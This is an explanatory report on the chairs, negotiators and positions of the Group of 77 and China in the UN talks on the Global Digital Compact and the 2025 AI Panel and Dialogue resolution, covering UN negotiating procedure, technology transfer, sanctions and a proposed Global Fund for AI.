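# Chairs and negotiators of the Group of 77 and China on UN AI texts, 2023–2025

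## Who speaks and who negotiates for the Group of 77 and China

The Group of 77 and China (the Group, or G77) is the largest bloc of developing countries at the United Nations. Its 77 founding members signed a joint declaration on 15 June 1964, at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development in Geneva. The Group has since grown to 134 members but kept the original number in its name. Its members have about 80 percent of the world's population, according to *Southern Solidarity* (Draguljić and Anspach, 2025). The name includes "and China" because China speaks jointly with the Group.

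Between 2023 and 2025 the Group took part in two UN negotiations that dealt with artificial intelligence. The first produced the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), an agreement on digital cooperation and AI that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. The second produced Assembly resolution 79/325 of August 2025, which established a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue). Cuba chaired the Group in 2023, Uganda in 2024 and Iraq in 2025. Diplomats from the chairing country delivered the Group's speeches but did not always negotiate on its behalf.

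The Group has chapters in several cities with UN offices, each with its own chair. The AI talks took place in New York, where the General Assembly meets. G77's *About the Group of 77* describes the chair as a "spokesman" who coordinates the Group's action, and the post rotates every year among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. *Statements by the Chair of the Group of 77* lists the ceremony on 13 January 2025 at which Uganda's ambassador, Adonia Ayebare, handed the chair to Iraq, whose foreign minister, Fuad Hussein, accepted it. The post has since returned to Latin America, with Uruguay's delegation delivering the G77 statement of 8 April 2026 on preparations for the Dialogue.

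The Group's 134 countries negotiate as one partly for the votes. The Assembly has 193 members with one vote each, so a united Group holds just over 69 percent, enough for the two-thirds majority required on the most important questions. Its counterparts know it could win any vote it chose to force. In interviews for Global Observatory's *Can the G77 Be the Voice of a Rising Global South?* (2024), delegates from richer countries complained about "blunt deletions" from drafts, maximalist demands and a new readiness to vote on texts that used to pass by consensus. The analysis treats a 2023 resolution on tax cooperation, which tasked an intergovernmental committee with starting work on a binding framework, as a sign that the Group was gaining ground.

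The other reason is that a small mission in New York may have only a handful of diplomats to cover the whole UN agenda. In the G77 statement of 30 January 2023, Cuba's ambassador asked the organisers of the Compact talks to keep in mind the "limited capacities of small delegations" facing many whole-day sessions. A joint position gives such a country a say in meetings that its own diplomats cannot attend.

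It is less certain how much say each member has. Draguljić and Anspach find that the Group's solidarity in the Assembly has held even as its members' incomes have diverged. Baumann, Novoselova and colleagues (2024), in *The Group of 77 and global dialogue*, describe a bloc that has grown more complex and diverse. *Powerful but dysfunctional?*, an article on the Group's internal decision-making that draws on interviews with UN delegates, reports that a few members dominate, decisions are not very inclusive, and informed input is often missing. A Group position is therefore best read as one that 134 governments allowed to stand, though some worked on it far more than others.

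Members also speak for themselves. On 29 February 2024, the Permanent Mission of Bangladesh to the UN (2024) aligned itself with the statement Uganda had just made for the Group, then made separate points about the least developed countries.

### From zero draft to adoption

The President of the General Assembly appoints ambassadors to facilitate talks of this kind, according to a handbook by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs. There are usually two, called co-facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Sweden and Rwanda first co-facilitated the Compact talks, and Zambia replaced Rwanda in 2024. Costa Rica and Spain co-facilitated the talks on the Panel and the Dialogue.

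The co-facilitators first hold consultations without a draft text. Delegations make general statements and send in written proposals, and the co-facilitators may circulate a paper of possible elements. The zero draft, which is the first full version, follows. The zero draft of the AI resolution appeared on 19 March 2025 (CADE, *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, 2025), two months after the first consultation.

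Delegations next go through the draft paragraph by paragraph, in passes called "readings". The facilitators can enter every proposed change in a compilation text, with the name of the country or group proposing it in square brackets. The Swiss handbook illustrates this with an invented resolution on chocolate, in which the EU and the G77 both want the word "Swiss" deleted and the G77 proposes an extra paragraph on the income of cocoa farmers. The label "G77" covers all 134 countries, so an outsider who obtains such a text cannot tell which of them wanted the change. When everyone accepts a paragraph, the facilitators mark it "agreed". If delegations cannot settle on new wording, they often fall back on "agreed language", meaning phrases from resolutions the Assembly has already adopted.

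Compilation makes drafts longer. The co-facilitators then cut and rewrite them, and issue the results as Rev1, Rev2 and so on. When they presented Rev1 of the Compact, Uganda's Marvin Ikondere applauded them in the G77 statement of 16 May 2024 for cutting more than 70 pages to 13 "without much alteration of the substance", and added that the Group would have to look more closely. That caution was sensible, because making the cuts gives the co-facilitators a good deal of power over what stays in the text.

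The Group has to negotiate twice at every stage, first among its own members and then with everyone else, so its chairs repeatedly asked for time. In the G77 statement of 12 February 2024, Uganda's deputy ambassador, Godfrey Kwoba, asked for an adequate gap between readings, above all between the release of the zero draft and the first reading.

Negotiations take place in informal meetings, and most of the bargaining leaves little record. The Swiss handbook distinguishes "formal informals", which are informal meetings of the Assembly, from "informal informals", which technically are not Assembly meetings. Informal informals have no interpretation or meeting records. Outsiders can usually see only the prepared statements, the successive drafts and the co-facilitators' letters.

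Once the co-facilitators think they have a deal, they put the draft under a silence procedure. They set a deadline, and if no state or group objects before it, the text counts as agreed. Diplomats use the interval to get final approval from their capitals. To object is to "break silence". The UN's *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020) spelled out one version for the months when the pandemic kept the Assembly from meeting:

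1. The President circulated the draft and allowed at least 72 hours.
2. A state that objected did so in writing.
3. The President then informed everyone that silence was broken, and could send the text back for more consultations.
4. A revised draft could go through another round.

Under those emergency rules, the Assembly adopted the resolution by silence. Normally, silence settles only the wording, and the Assembly still has to meet to adopt the text.

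The 72-hour silence period is not a general rule either. On 17 July 2025 the co-facilitators of the AI resolution, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), sent out the fourth revision and gave delegations until 1 p.m. the next day. That left the Group about a day to find out whether 134 governments could accept the text. A silence procedure can also fail, as it did on the Compact in the summer of 2024.

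If agreement on the text holds, the President can table it in his or her own name, as happened with the AI resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), draft document A/79/L.118. Adoption by consensus then means that no country asks for a vote, though newspapers tend to write "unanimously", which suggests that every country voted yes.

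### The chair and the lead negotiator

In a formal debate, the chairs of groups speak early, after visiting leaders and ministers and before individual countries. The chair reads out the position that the members have already agreed, and has no position to present where they have not agreed. In the G77 statement of 14 March 2025, for example, Iraq's delegation rejected some ideas for the Panel outright, but on the make-up of the Panel's secretariat said only that "we are still having internal discussions".

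A lead negotiator has a different job, which is to sit through the readings of one text and negotiate its wording for the Group. The chair's own diplomats can do this, or the Group can give the task to another member, as it did twice in 2025 while Iraq was chair. In March the Assembly adopted a resolution on how it would review the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), the UN summit of 2003 and 2005 on digital policy. Iraq spoke for the Group, and in the G77 statement of 25 March 2025 it thanked Uganda's delegation for its work in the "role of coordinator". Kenya's ambassador was one of the resolution's two co-facilitators.

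Kenya negotiated the AI resolution for the Group. When the Assembly adopted the text on 26 August 2025, Iraq's delegation again spoke for the Group and thanked Kenya's delegation for "exemplary representation of the Group throughout the eight-month negotiation process" (G77, *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, 2025). Kenya's role is about as well established as anything in these talks, because the statement is the Group's own record, the chair read it out in front of the whole membership, and Iraq had no obvious reason to give Kenya credit it could have claimed for itself.

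The statement does not name any individual, but two articles from Kenya do. *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance* (Mwaniki, 2025), published two days after the adoption, identifies Tony Oweke of Kenya's UN mission in New York as "the G77's lead negotiator" and reports a tribute to him from Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology. *Kenya leads Global South to historic UN Consensus on AI Governance* (Wanja), an article for Kenya's state broadcaster, also calls Oweke lead negotiator and gives his post as economic adviser. The two articles share several quotations almost word for word, so they probably draw on the same Kenyan press material and should count as one source. There is no particular reason to doubt them on Oweke, since Kenya's mission would know whom it sent to negotiate.

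Both present Kenya as the bridge-builder that turned division into consensus, but this larger claim needs more caution because the evidence is mostly statements by Kenyan officials about their own country. The most informative comes from Ekitela Lokaale, Kenya's ambassador to the UN. He spoke of the trust the Group had placed in Kenya, but also said that fellow ambassadors from every region had stepped in "on many occasions" to unlock stalemates, so Oweke was not settling the hardest points alone.

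Mwaniki says the negotiations lasted six months, while the Group says eight. The first consultation, on 17 January 2025, was a little over seven months before the adoption on 26 August. Six months would fit if Mwaniki counted only to the silence deadline in July. A month after the adoption, Citizen Digital's *Kenya takes centre stage in shaping Africa's AI future* (2025) described Kenya as still leading the Group's negotiations on AI and data governance, but this source is also Kenyan press.

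### The roster, 2023–2025

The Group gives nearly all its speeches the same title, so readers can distinguish them only by date. Most headings of its speeches on the Compact give the speaker's name and rank.

Cuba changed ambassadors during its year in the chair. Pedro Luis Pedroso Cuesta spoke for the Group in January 2023, but the UN's *Presentation of Credentials in 2023* lists Gerardo Peñalver Portal as taking up the post on 3 April. Two other Cuban diplomats delivered G77 statements at separate sessions on 25 May. Adiel Guevara Rodríguez, a third secretary, spoke on AI and emerging technologies, and Mercedes De Armas García, a minister counsellor and several ranks higher, spoke on digital trust and security. Junior diplomats often handle a subject from day to day, so the choice of one for the AI session does not necessarily mean that the Group thought the subject unimportant. Uganda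 also had a third secretary, Ikondere, deliver the G77 statement of 29 February 2024.

The record for Iraq's year is less clear. Abbas Kadhom Obaid spoke as chair in January 2025, but Iraq's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Iraq's Representative to UN Meets Under Secretary General for Counter-Terrorism*, lists him as chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who runs a mission in the absence of an ambassador. Lukman Al-Faily presented his credentials as permanent representative on 24 July, according to Kurdistan24's *Lukman Faily Assumes Role as Iraq's UN Envoy* (2025). That was a week after the fourth revision went out and a month before the adoption. A photograph by IISD/ENB (2025) shows him in the post on 17 November.

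| Year and chair | Head of the chair's UN mission | Speakers for the Group | Text under negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Cuba | Pedro Luis Pedroso Cuesta; Gerardo Peñalver Portal from 3 April | Pedroso Cuesta, permanent representative, 30 January; Adiel Guevara Rodríguez, third secretary, 25 May; Mercedes De Armas García, minister counsellor, 25 May | The Compact (consultations only, no draft yet) |
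| 2024, Uganda | Adonia Ayebare | Godfrey Kwoba, deputy permanent representative, 12 February; Marvin Ikondere, third secretary, 29 February and 16 May; Robinah Nabbanja, prime minister, 22 September | The Compact (on 22 September, as an annex to the Pact for the Future) |
| 2024, Uganda | Adonia Ayebare | Ayebare, permanent representative, 16 April | The Pact for the Future |
| 2025, Iraq | Abbas Kadhom Obaid, chargé d'affaires, in January and March; Lukman Al-Faily from 24 July | "Delegation of Iraq", no name: 17 January, 19 February, 14 March, 26 August | Resolution 79/325 on the Panel and the Dialogue |

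The missing names for 2025 cannot be inferred from the Group's credit lines, because a statement credited only to the delegation may still have been delivered by Obaid. The G77 statement of 12 March 2025, from a forum on development cooperation, carries only the delegation's name, but *Iraq Participates in 2025 Development Cooperation Forum* (2025), from Iraq's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Obaid was the speaker. On 17 January, the Group credited the AI statement only to the delegation and credited Obaid by name for a speech at another event, but this difference does not show that someone else read the AI statement.

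The larger gap is in 2024, when Uganda's diplomats spoke for the Group on the Compact but no known record shows who handled the line-by-line talks. In her speech welcoming the adoption of the Pact and its annexes, which the South Centre published as *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2024), Nabbanja thanked the six countries that had co-facilitated the talks but no coordinator from within the Group. This is weak evidence that there was no coordinator, because a prime minister is unlikely to thank a negotiator in a summit address. Indonesia's mission convened a meeting of the Group on the Compact in February 2024, as Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recorded in *Iran's Statement Before G77 and China Informal Consultations* (2024), but that meeting was in Geneva and the negotiation was in New York. Uganda may well have negotiated for the Group itself, but on the AI resolution a year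 later, Iraq's delegation delivered all the Group's known statements while Kenya negotiated.

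## The position set out under Cuba in 2023

The Group worked out most of its position on AI in 2023, before the Compact had a draft. When Cuba's foreign minister, Bruno Rodríguez Parrilla, took over as chair of the Group on 12 January, he argued that scientific and technical development was "monopolized by a club of countries" that held most of the patents, technologies and research centres. Common Dreams' *Havana Declaration Outlines Vision for Building Just World Economy* carried the remark. The declaration in the title predates the one the Group adopted in Havana that September.

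### The first speeches

At the first consultation on the Compact, on 30 January, the Group did not mention AI. Cuba's ambassador spent much of the G77 statement on procedure, and insisted that member states should drive the process even though companies and civil society were sending in their views. He then named a dozen priorities, beginning with closing the digital divide. Others included technology transfer to developing countries, an end to "technological monopoly", and a call for states to refrain from "unilateral economic, financial or trade measures", meaning sanctions, which the Group also calls unilateral coercive measures.

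Sweden and Rwanda then ran thematic sessions through the spring, which the Group used to explain why it wanted these things. In the G77 statement of 27 March, on connectivity, Cuba pointed out that 96 percent of the world's offline population live in developing countries. It blamed missing infrastructure, expensive equipment and a lack of skills, along with other causes including technological monopoly and sanctions.

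The G77 showed its attachment to WSIS most clearly in its 13 April statement on Internet governance. It wanted Internet governance to keep following the Declaration of Principles and plan of action that WSIS produced in Geneva in 2003, and the Tunis Agenda of 2005. Part of the Tunis Agenda's appeal was a paragraph on "enhanced cooperation", which would let governments handle international Internet policy "on an equal footing". The Group complained that nobody had really put this into practice. It also wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for Internet governance, with each country free to choose its own model.

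In the G77's 24 April statement on data, Cuba cited UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, and warned that developing countries could become "mere raw data providers" to a few global platforms, which would keep most of the value. It said that no one country or company should write the rules alone and that the UN needed to play "a key role". The same worry applies to AI, since companies train models on data, but the Group did not make the connection when it discussed AI a month later.

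### The two statements of 25 May

The Group's speech on AI and other emerging technologies is short, and most of it is about development. Its main worry was that AI would widen the digital divide. Cuba cited an UNCTAD report on how much AI might add to the global economy by 2030, between $13 trillion and $16 trillion, and said developing countries would need better infrastructure as the technology progressed, above all fast Internet connections. The G77 statement then made these requests:

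- Countries should share what they know about developing and using emerging technologies, through international cooperation and multilateral forums.
- The Compact could "explore the possibility" of norms, principles and regulatory standards on using AI to speed up sustainable development, with the effective participation of developing countries.
- Developing countries should get help with capacity-building for the "productive use" of new technologies.
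- The Compact should "consider and evaluate the need" for an international technology framework in line with the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. The framework could offer developing countries preferential access to advanced technologies, build up their productive capacities, end "discriminatory restrictions" and promote research.
- The use of AI in information and communication technologies should take the WSIS Declaration of Principles into account, "as appropriate".

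Much of this wording is cautious. On a literal reading, the Group asked only for the Compact to address whether a technology framework was needed and whether standards were possible. The Group did not use the words "technology transfer", although preferential access to advanced technologies is much the same thing. It proposed little for the UN to do beyond hosting the Compact, and nothing like the Panel or the Dialogue of 2025. Any standards were meant to promote development, with no mention of limiting harm.

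The speech does not deal with accidents, loss of human control, military use, bias, human rights or jobs, and it does not ask for computing power. Other participants in the sessions did raise risks. In their summary letter of 1 September, which the digital policy observatory Digital Watch published as *Global Digital Compact* (2023), the Swedish and Rwandan ambassadors reported calls for guardrails, standards and "risk-based approaches" to AI.

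The Group probably focused on access because its 134 governments could readily agree on it, and because many of them saw being left without AI as the more pressing danger. Some of the subjects it left out had sessions of their own, which might explain the omission, but the Group did not mention AI in its statement on digital trust and security either. That statement covered disinformation, cybercrime and control of the Internet's core infrastructure, and argued that sanctions against developing countries undermine "digital trust" and make it harder for their people to get online (G77 statement of 25 May).

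The Group dated both speeches 25 May. The schedule China Daily (2023) printed in April listed digital trust and security for that day and another session for 2 June, so either the organisers changed the programme or the Group misdated the AI speech.

### The written contribution

*G77 and China inputs to the Global Digital Compact discussions*, a 73-paragraph paper by the Group of 77, sets out the position most fully. The paper is undated, but Cuba told a General Assembly committee on 6 October that the Group had already sent its contribution. Four paragraphs on AI match the speech almost word for word. Someone evidently copied one from the other, but without a date it is hard to tell which came first.

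The rest of the paper goes further than the speech. The Group asked for a "dedicated international mechanism" to develop technology and transfer it to developing countries, and for long-term, low-interest funds for digital infrastructure. It wanted a guarantee against restrictions on developing countries' access to digital equipment. It also wanted the Compact to encourage digital public goods, which might include open-source software and "open artificial intelligence models", as long as these complied with international and domestic law.

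The Group was firmer on WSIS than it had been in the AI speech. Its paper says the Geneva and Tunis texts "shall lay down the guiding principles" for any new mechanism on digital cooperation, including the Compact. The Group's stated reason was that WSIS rests on principles that favour development. The Group also had an interest in the older texts because they came with institutions its members already knew. It warned that the Compact talks should not diminish the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, the UN body that follows up on WSIS. The paper also reaffirms states' sovereign right to govern "the digital sphere within their jurisdiction".

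The Group raised sanctions twice. It wanted the Compact to reject them and call for urgent measures to eliminate them, and it wanted recognition that they keep people in developing countries off the Internet. In the same passage, it objected to dominant states using digital technology as a tool of "containment and suppression" against others. China describes American limits on its access to advanced chips in similar terms, though the Group named no country.

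Cuba had an obvious reason to press the point, because it had been under a US embargo for more than sixty years, but other members of the Group of 77 also supported it. Uganda's deputy ambassador delivered the group's statement of 1 November 2023 against the embargo, which put Cuba's losses at more than $4.8 billion in the year to February. Uganda and Iraq kept the demand when they were chair. Iraq rejected sanctions in the group's statement of 16 September 2025 because they "restrict access to technology". Cuba may have made sanctions more prominent in the digital texts, but the speeches cannot show who asked for which line.

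### The Havana summit

Cuba's largest event as chair was a summit on science, technology and innovation in Havana on 15 and 16 September. More than 1,300 people from 116 countries attended, including 31 heads of state and government, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *Declaration of the Summit of Heads of State of the G77+China* (2023). Cuba's president, Miguel Díaz-Canel, said one aim was to find common positions that members could take to other forums (Vera Lopez, *In final declaration, G77 rejects "digital monopolies"*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the Group to take a leading role on the Compact so that "the wealthy and the privileged" would not write the rules for new technologies by themselves (UN News, *Guterres urges G77 and China to champion multilateralism 'rooted in equality'*, 2023).

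The leaders adopted the Group of 77's 47-paragraph *Havana Declaration on "Current Development Challenges"* (2023), in which they agreed only to "work towards a strong and concerted position" on the Compact. In July the Group had told other delegations, in a statement on the scope of the Summit of the Future (Group of 77, 2023), that its position on the wider summit was still unfinished. The leaders did repeat that the WSIS texts should supply the guiding principles for digital cooperation, along with the demands on sanctions and on access to equipment.

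In Havana the leaders also strengthened the Group's wording on a technology framework. The May speech had said that such a framework "could" offer preferential access to advanced technologies. The leaders said that it "should", and that it should include the Compact.

Two press accounts of the declaration differ from its text. Vera Lopez reported that the leaders had criticised "digital monopolies". The English text has "technological monopolies" and the Spanish has "monopolios tecnológicos", so the objection covers patents and machinery as well as online platforms. Digital Watch's *Havana declaration* reported support for "open-source models" and suggested that this could shape the Group's approach to AI. The leaders had endorsed "open-science models", meaning public access to research results. The Group's support for open AI models appears instead in its written contribution to the Compact.

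Digital Watch also found no reference to AI in the declaration, but there is one. Paragraph 31, which is mainly about affordable and reliable connectivity, ends with a call to ensure "ethical, reliable, and more equitable development, access and use of artificial intelligence". The same clause appears in the Spanish version and in the copy of the Group of 77 text on the South African foreign ministry's website. Prensa Latina's *G77+China praises significance of deepening North-South cooperation* (2023) reported the clause on the day of adoption, so it was not added later.

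Digital Watch may have worked from an earlier draft. It quotes the phrase "active participation" where the published declaration has "active contribution", and it counts thirteen uses of the word "digital" where the published English text has ten. VOV World, a Vietnamese broadcaster, counted 46 points in the declaration, which has 47. If a draft without the AI clause did circulate, the clause was added late. Careless reading would also explain all of these discrepancies, and Digital Watch could have missed the clause by searching for "AI", an abbreviation the declaration never uses.

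The leaders gave AI half a sentence at the end of a paragraph on connectivity. Digital Watch thought the Group had kept quiet about AI and wondered whether it feared that AI would draw attention away from the digital divide. The brevity and placement of the mention give that guess some support. Some leaders said more in their own statements, including Guyana's prime minister, who called for international cooperation and support for local laws to deal with AI's ethical, legal and political questions (Phillips (2023), in *Statement by Honourable Prime Minister Brigadier (Ret'd) Mark Phillips*). But the leaders may simply have seen no need to go into AI in their joint text, since the summit covered science in general, from vaccines to climate, and the Group had already addressed AI in the Compact talks.

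### The autumn statements and the handover

Rodríguez Parrilla took the Havana results to New York within a week. In the G77 statement of 21 September, he asked that they inform the Pact for the Future and said that any outcome of the 2024 summit would "have to" call on states to refrain from sanctions that break international law. On 6 October the Group again listed its priorities for digital cooperation, this time including AI. It also said that technology transfer should take place on "concessional and preferential terms".

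The most important statement of the autumn for AI came on 11 December, in talks on the Pact's chapter on science and technology. The Group had already objected to the chapter's "excessive and negative caveating of technology transfer language" in a letter of 17 August, meaning that the drafters had attached more conditions to the promise of technology transfer than states had accepted in the UN's 2030 Agenda in 2015. Cuba called this unacceptable and asked for "concrete solutions" on transfer from developed to developing countries.

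The Group then made a demand it had only touched on in May, that all countries have a "full and equal" part in any decisions on recommendations for the international governance of AI, and that any framework take the needs of developing countries into account (G77 statement of 11 December). The recommendations were probably those of the advisory body on AI that Guterres had set up in October, whose members he had chosen himself. The Group also acknowledged "risks" in the use of AI and other new technologies but did not name any. It did not mention sanctions. It wanted the Pact to contain only a placeholder on digital cooperation until the Compact talks had ended.

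Cuba handed the chair to Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, in Kampala on 21 January 2024 (Odyek and Kashaka, *Count on our support, Cuba tells Museveni as he chairs G77+China*). Museveni listed digital cooperation among his aims, after climate change, tax and illicit financial flows (State House Uganda). Three weeks later, in its first statement on the Compact, Uganda repeated most of Cuba's demands, many of them word for word.

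| Demand | AI speech, 25 May 2023 | Havana declaration, September 2023 | Pact statement, 11 December 2023 | Uganda on the Compact, 12 February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to technology | A framework that "could" offer preferential access | A framework that "should" offer it | Transfer "on favorable terms" | Both the framework and transfer on favourable terms |
| Sanctions | No mention | Immediate elimination | No mention | States should refrain from them |
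| Technological monopolies | No mention | Outright rejection | They "could hinder" development | An end to them |
| WSIS | AI should take its principles into account | Guiding principles for digital cooperation | No mention | Basis for Internet governance |
| A say in AI governance | "Effective participation" of developing countries | No mention | "Full and equal participation of all countries" | The same, with a leading role for the UN |

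Uganda dropped the phrase about ending "discriminatory restrictions" from its description of the technology framework, though it objected to sanctions twice elsewhere in the speech. It also referred the co-facilitators to the 2023 paper for specific proposals, so the Group did not have to draw up a new position before the zero draft.

The co-facilitators had not included all of the position the Group set out under Cuba. Their September summary did not mention technology transfer, and in December Cuba complained that members had had no chance to comment on the co-facilitators' issues paper. In the G77 statement of 12 February, Uganda told them that the paper still contained nothing on technology transfer from developed to developing countries, a point the Group had raised "repeatedly".

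## The Global Digital Compact talks under Uganda in 2024

The co-facilitators, Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia, circulated an outline of the Compact early in 2024. For AI, it had only a "placeholder pending ongoing discussions". Uganda asked the co-facilitators why in the G77 statement of 29 February. One of those discussions was about a General Assembly resolution on AI that the United States was preparing. The Group called such talks "preliminary attempts to start discussions" and insisted that they "should not preempt" the Compact.

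The Group also told the co-facilitators what it wanted in the text:

- "inclusive and equal participation by all countries" in AI governance
- a "vital leading role by the UN"
- capacity-building for developing countries, and the transfer of technology and knowledge to them
- "measurable commitments" throughout the Compact, so that someone could later check whether states had kept them
- monitoring of the means of implementation, including financing mechanisms

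The last of these would have made the reviews cover both what richer countries had provided and what developing countries had done with it.

Most of this came from the 2023 position. But Uganda, unlike Cuba, named a risk from AI. In the G77 statement of 7 February on the Pact's science chapter, it said that any AI framework should address "potential misuse, including for criminal purposes".

Uganda had also asked for enough time between the zero draft and its first reading. The co-facilitators sent the draft with a letter on 1 April and started the reading eleven days later, on 12 April, with written comments due by 18 April, according to Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact*.

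### The two Assembly resolutions on AI

The Assembly adopted the American resolution without a vote on 21 March as resolution 78/265, "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development". At the start of July it adopted a second resolution, led by China, also without a vote. This was resolution 78/311, "Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence".

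Some accounts mix up General Assembly resolutions 78/265 and 78/311. Surasky (2024), in *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, describes 78/311 as closer to American positions and 78/265 as aligned with China's. The Assembly numbers its resolutions in sequence, so 78/265 must be the US-sponsored text from March. DENIC, the registry for Germany's .de domain, identifies the sponsors correctly in its column *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024).

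The two resolutions are easy to confuse because they overlap. Both deal only with civilian AI and call for help to developing countries so that an AI divide does not follow the digital one. In resolution 78/265, the Assembly also called on states and others not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. Resolution 78/311 is almost entirely about capacity-building. Neither resolution created a new body or a fund.

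The Group cared about pre-emption because, if the March resolution had settled the UN's position on AI for the year, the Compact could have done little more than repeat it. Fiona Alexander, a former US Commerce Department official, took the opposite view in *UN Attempts AI Power Grab* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CEPA. She treated the March resolution, which the Group had called preliminary, as a settled baseline, and complained that the Compact's AI proposals departed from what governments had agreed in it.

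China's resolution was easier for the Group, because in it the whole Assembly backed a demand the Group had been making for over a year. But it came too late to shape most of the drafting, and less than two weeks later the co-facilitators weakened the Compact's passage on AI funding. Surasky found it incredible that the co-facilitators' July draft referred to neither resolution. The Group's own reservations did not last. In its July 2026 statement at the first Global Dialogue, it counted both resolutions among the "landmark" ones on which the UN's work on AI was built.

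### The UN's role, from the zero draft to Rev3

By April, the co-facilitators had replaced the placeholder with a zero draft passage recognising "the central role of the UN in supporting AI governance". Devex quoted the phrase in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, an article on an American paper that pushed back against such ideas. Rev2 described the UN's role as "critical" by 26 June, and the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) described it as "important" on 11 July, although the Group had asked for "leading".

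The Group sounded fairly content when the co-facilitators presented Rev1 in May. In its 16 May statement, it noted that they had tried to include "several key aspects of the G77", and it promised flexibility. It did not single out any paragraph for change. It also spoke of "realist achievable goals", a milder request than asking for measurable commitments.

Later revisions cut back the AI chapter. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) reports that in Rev2 the co-facilitators replaced a proposed International Contact Group on AI with an annual Dialogue. They also no longer expected the Panel to help develop common definitions of AI or measures to reduce its risks. In Rev3 they removed the word "annual" and opened the Dialogue to "all relevant stakeholders", whereas Rev2 had described a meeting of member states informed by contributions from others.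 This opening moved away from the Group's position that governments should be in charge. But the co-facilitators also wrote that an "intergovernmental process" would settle the terms for both bodies, which gave the Group another chance to press its position. One of the two facilitators of that process would come from a developing country.

Western critics thought the UN was getting too large a role in AI governance. Alexander called the plans a "backroom UN power grab" and warned that they could open the door to China and to autocratic control of AI. She argued that many other bodies were already working on AI, including the G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe and new safety institutes in the United States, Japan and Canada. Most of the Group's members have no seat in any of these. They do have seats in UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which she also named, so her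 point that the UN in New York was neglecting its own specialised agencies is harder to dismiss.

The Group based its case for the UN on its standing demand that every country have an equal part in decisions on AI. In 2026 it called the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum". In its statement of 12 February, the G77 had objected to the idea of new review mechanisms for the Compact, and it later welcomed a promise to build on existing ones, so it shared some of the Western worry about duplication.

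Another complaint came from more than 30 of the people who had built the Internet, including Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee. They warned in July that the talks could give governments more control over it (Lynch, 2024, *Who will control the internet?*). Campaigners who wanted stronger public rules for technology companies defended the Compact in response. According to Bot Populi's *The Imperatives of Digital Governance Today*, Cerf then co-wrote a letter on 19 August endorsing Rev3. He did so as chair of the leadership panel of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual open meeting on Internet policy.

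### A fund for AI, 2024 to 2026

The Group had asked for money in general terms. In Rev2, published on the UN website, the co-facilitators asked the Secretary-General to "establish a Global Fund for AI for Sustainable Development", talk to possible donors and report back within 12 months, but they had already dropped the initial sum named in an earlier draft. The fund was among the recommendations of the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, whose unpublished report leaked in early July. The idea is not known to have originated in a speech by the Group.

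The co-facilitators removed the fund in Rev3, fifteen days after Rev2, and only invited the Secretary-General to "develop innovative financing options" for the Assembly to consider. In June they had also encouraged "public and private investment", but now they looked "particularly" to the private sector and philanthropy. They cut a sentence from the Compact's opening that said closing digital divides would require "adequate, sufficient and predictable means of implementation". They added a principle on providing those means to developing countries, but Surasky thought the cuts reduced it to an expression of good wishes.

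The leaders adopted something in between. They requested "innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building", according to the text reproduced in *Objective 5.9*, a United Nations page that tracks the Compact's implementation. The options must take into account the advisory body's recommendations "on a Global Fund on AI" and be "complementary to relevant United Nations funding mechanisms". Compared with Rev3, the adopted text helped the Group by changing the invitation to a request and naming the fund again. It also added the word "voluntary", which protected donors. It is unknown who proposed each change.

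Secretary-General António Guterres responded in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, the fund would help countries with almost no AI capacity reach a basic level, meaning some computing power and data, trained people, models they could adapt and a national strategy. In 2024, 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, compared with 59 percent of all UN members. Other planned funding was uneven. Even if a $60 billion fund announced for Africa reached all 54 countries there, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still get nothing from the schemes announced so far.

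Governments and foundations would supply most of the money. Guterres also suggested that large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of relevant transactions, and that creditors cancel some debts in return for spending on AI. He described the platforms' contribution as a donation rather than a tax. Donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would sit on the steering committee.

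The UN's tracking page accurately marks the Compact's request as "completed", but only because the request was for a report. In February 2026 Guterres was seeking $3 billion for the Global Fund on AI, the top of his range, according to the Daily Tribune (2026). The plan for the first Dialogue left out the fund. In the G77 statement of 8 April 2026, Uruguay asked for more attention to financing, including "references to the Global Fund on AI", and suggested discussing it in the session on capacity-building.

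When the Dialogue met in Geneva that July, nearly two years after the Compact, the Group was still calling for "operationalizing" the voluntary financing options. It did not mention the fund, perhaps choosing wording that more donors could accept.

### Silence broken twice

The co-facilitators put Rev3 under a silence procedure that ended at 3 p.m. in New York on 16 July, according to ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024). The procedure failed, and Disspain's mailing-list message, *Blog on the GDC and Internet governance* (2024), named the objectors as the G77, India, Russia, the United States, the UK, the European Commission, the group of Canada, Australia and New Zealand, "and others". DENIC's column gives the date as 17 July, but 16 July is almost certainly right because Disspain wrote at 9:45 p.m. Central European time that day, 45 minutes after the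 deadline.

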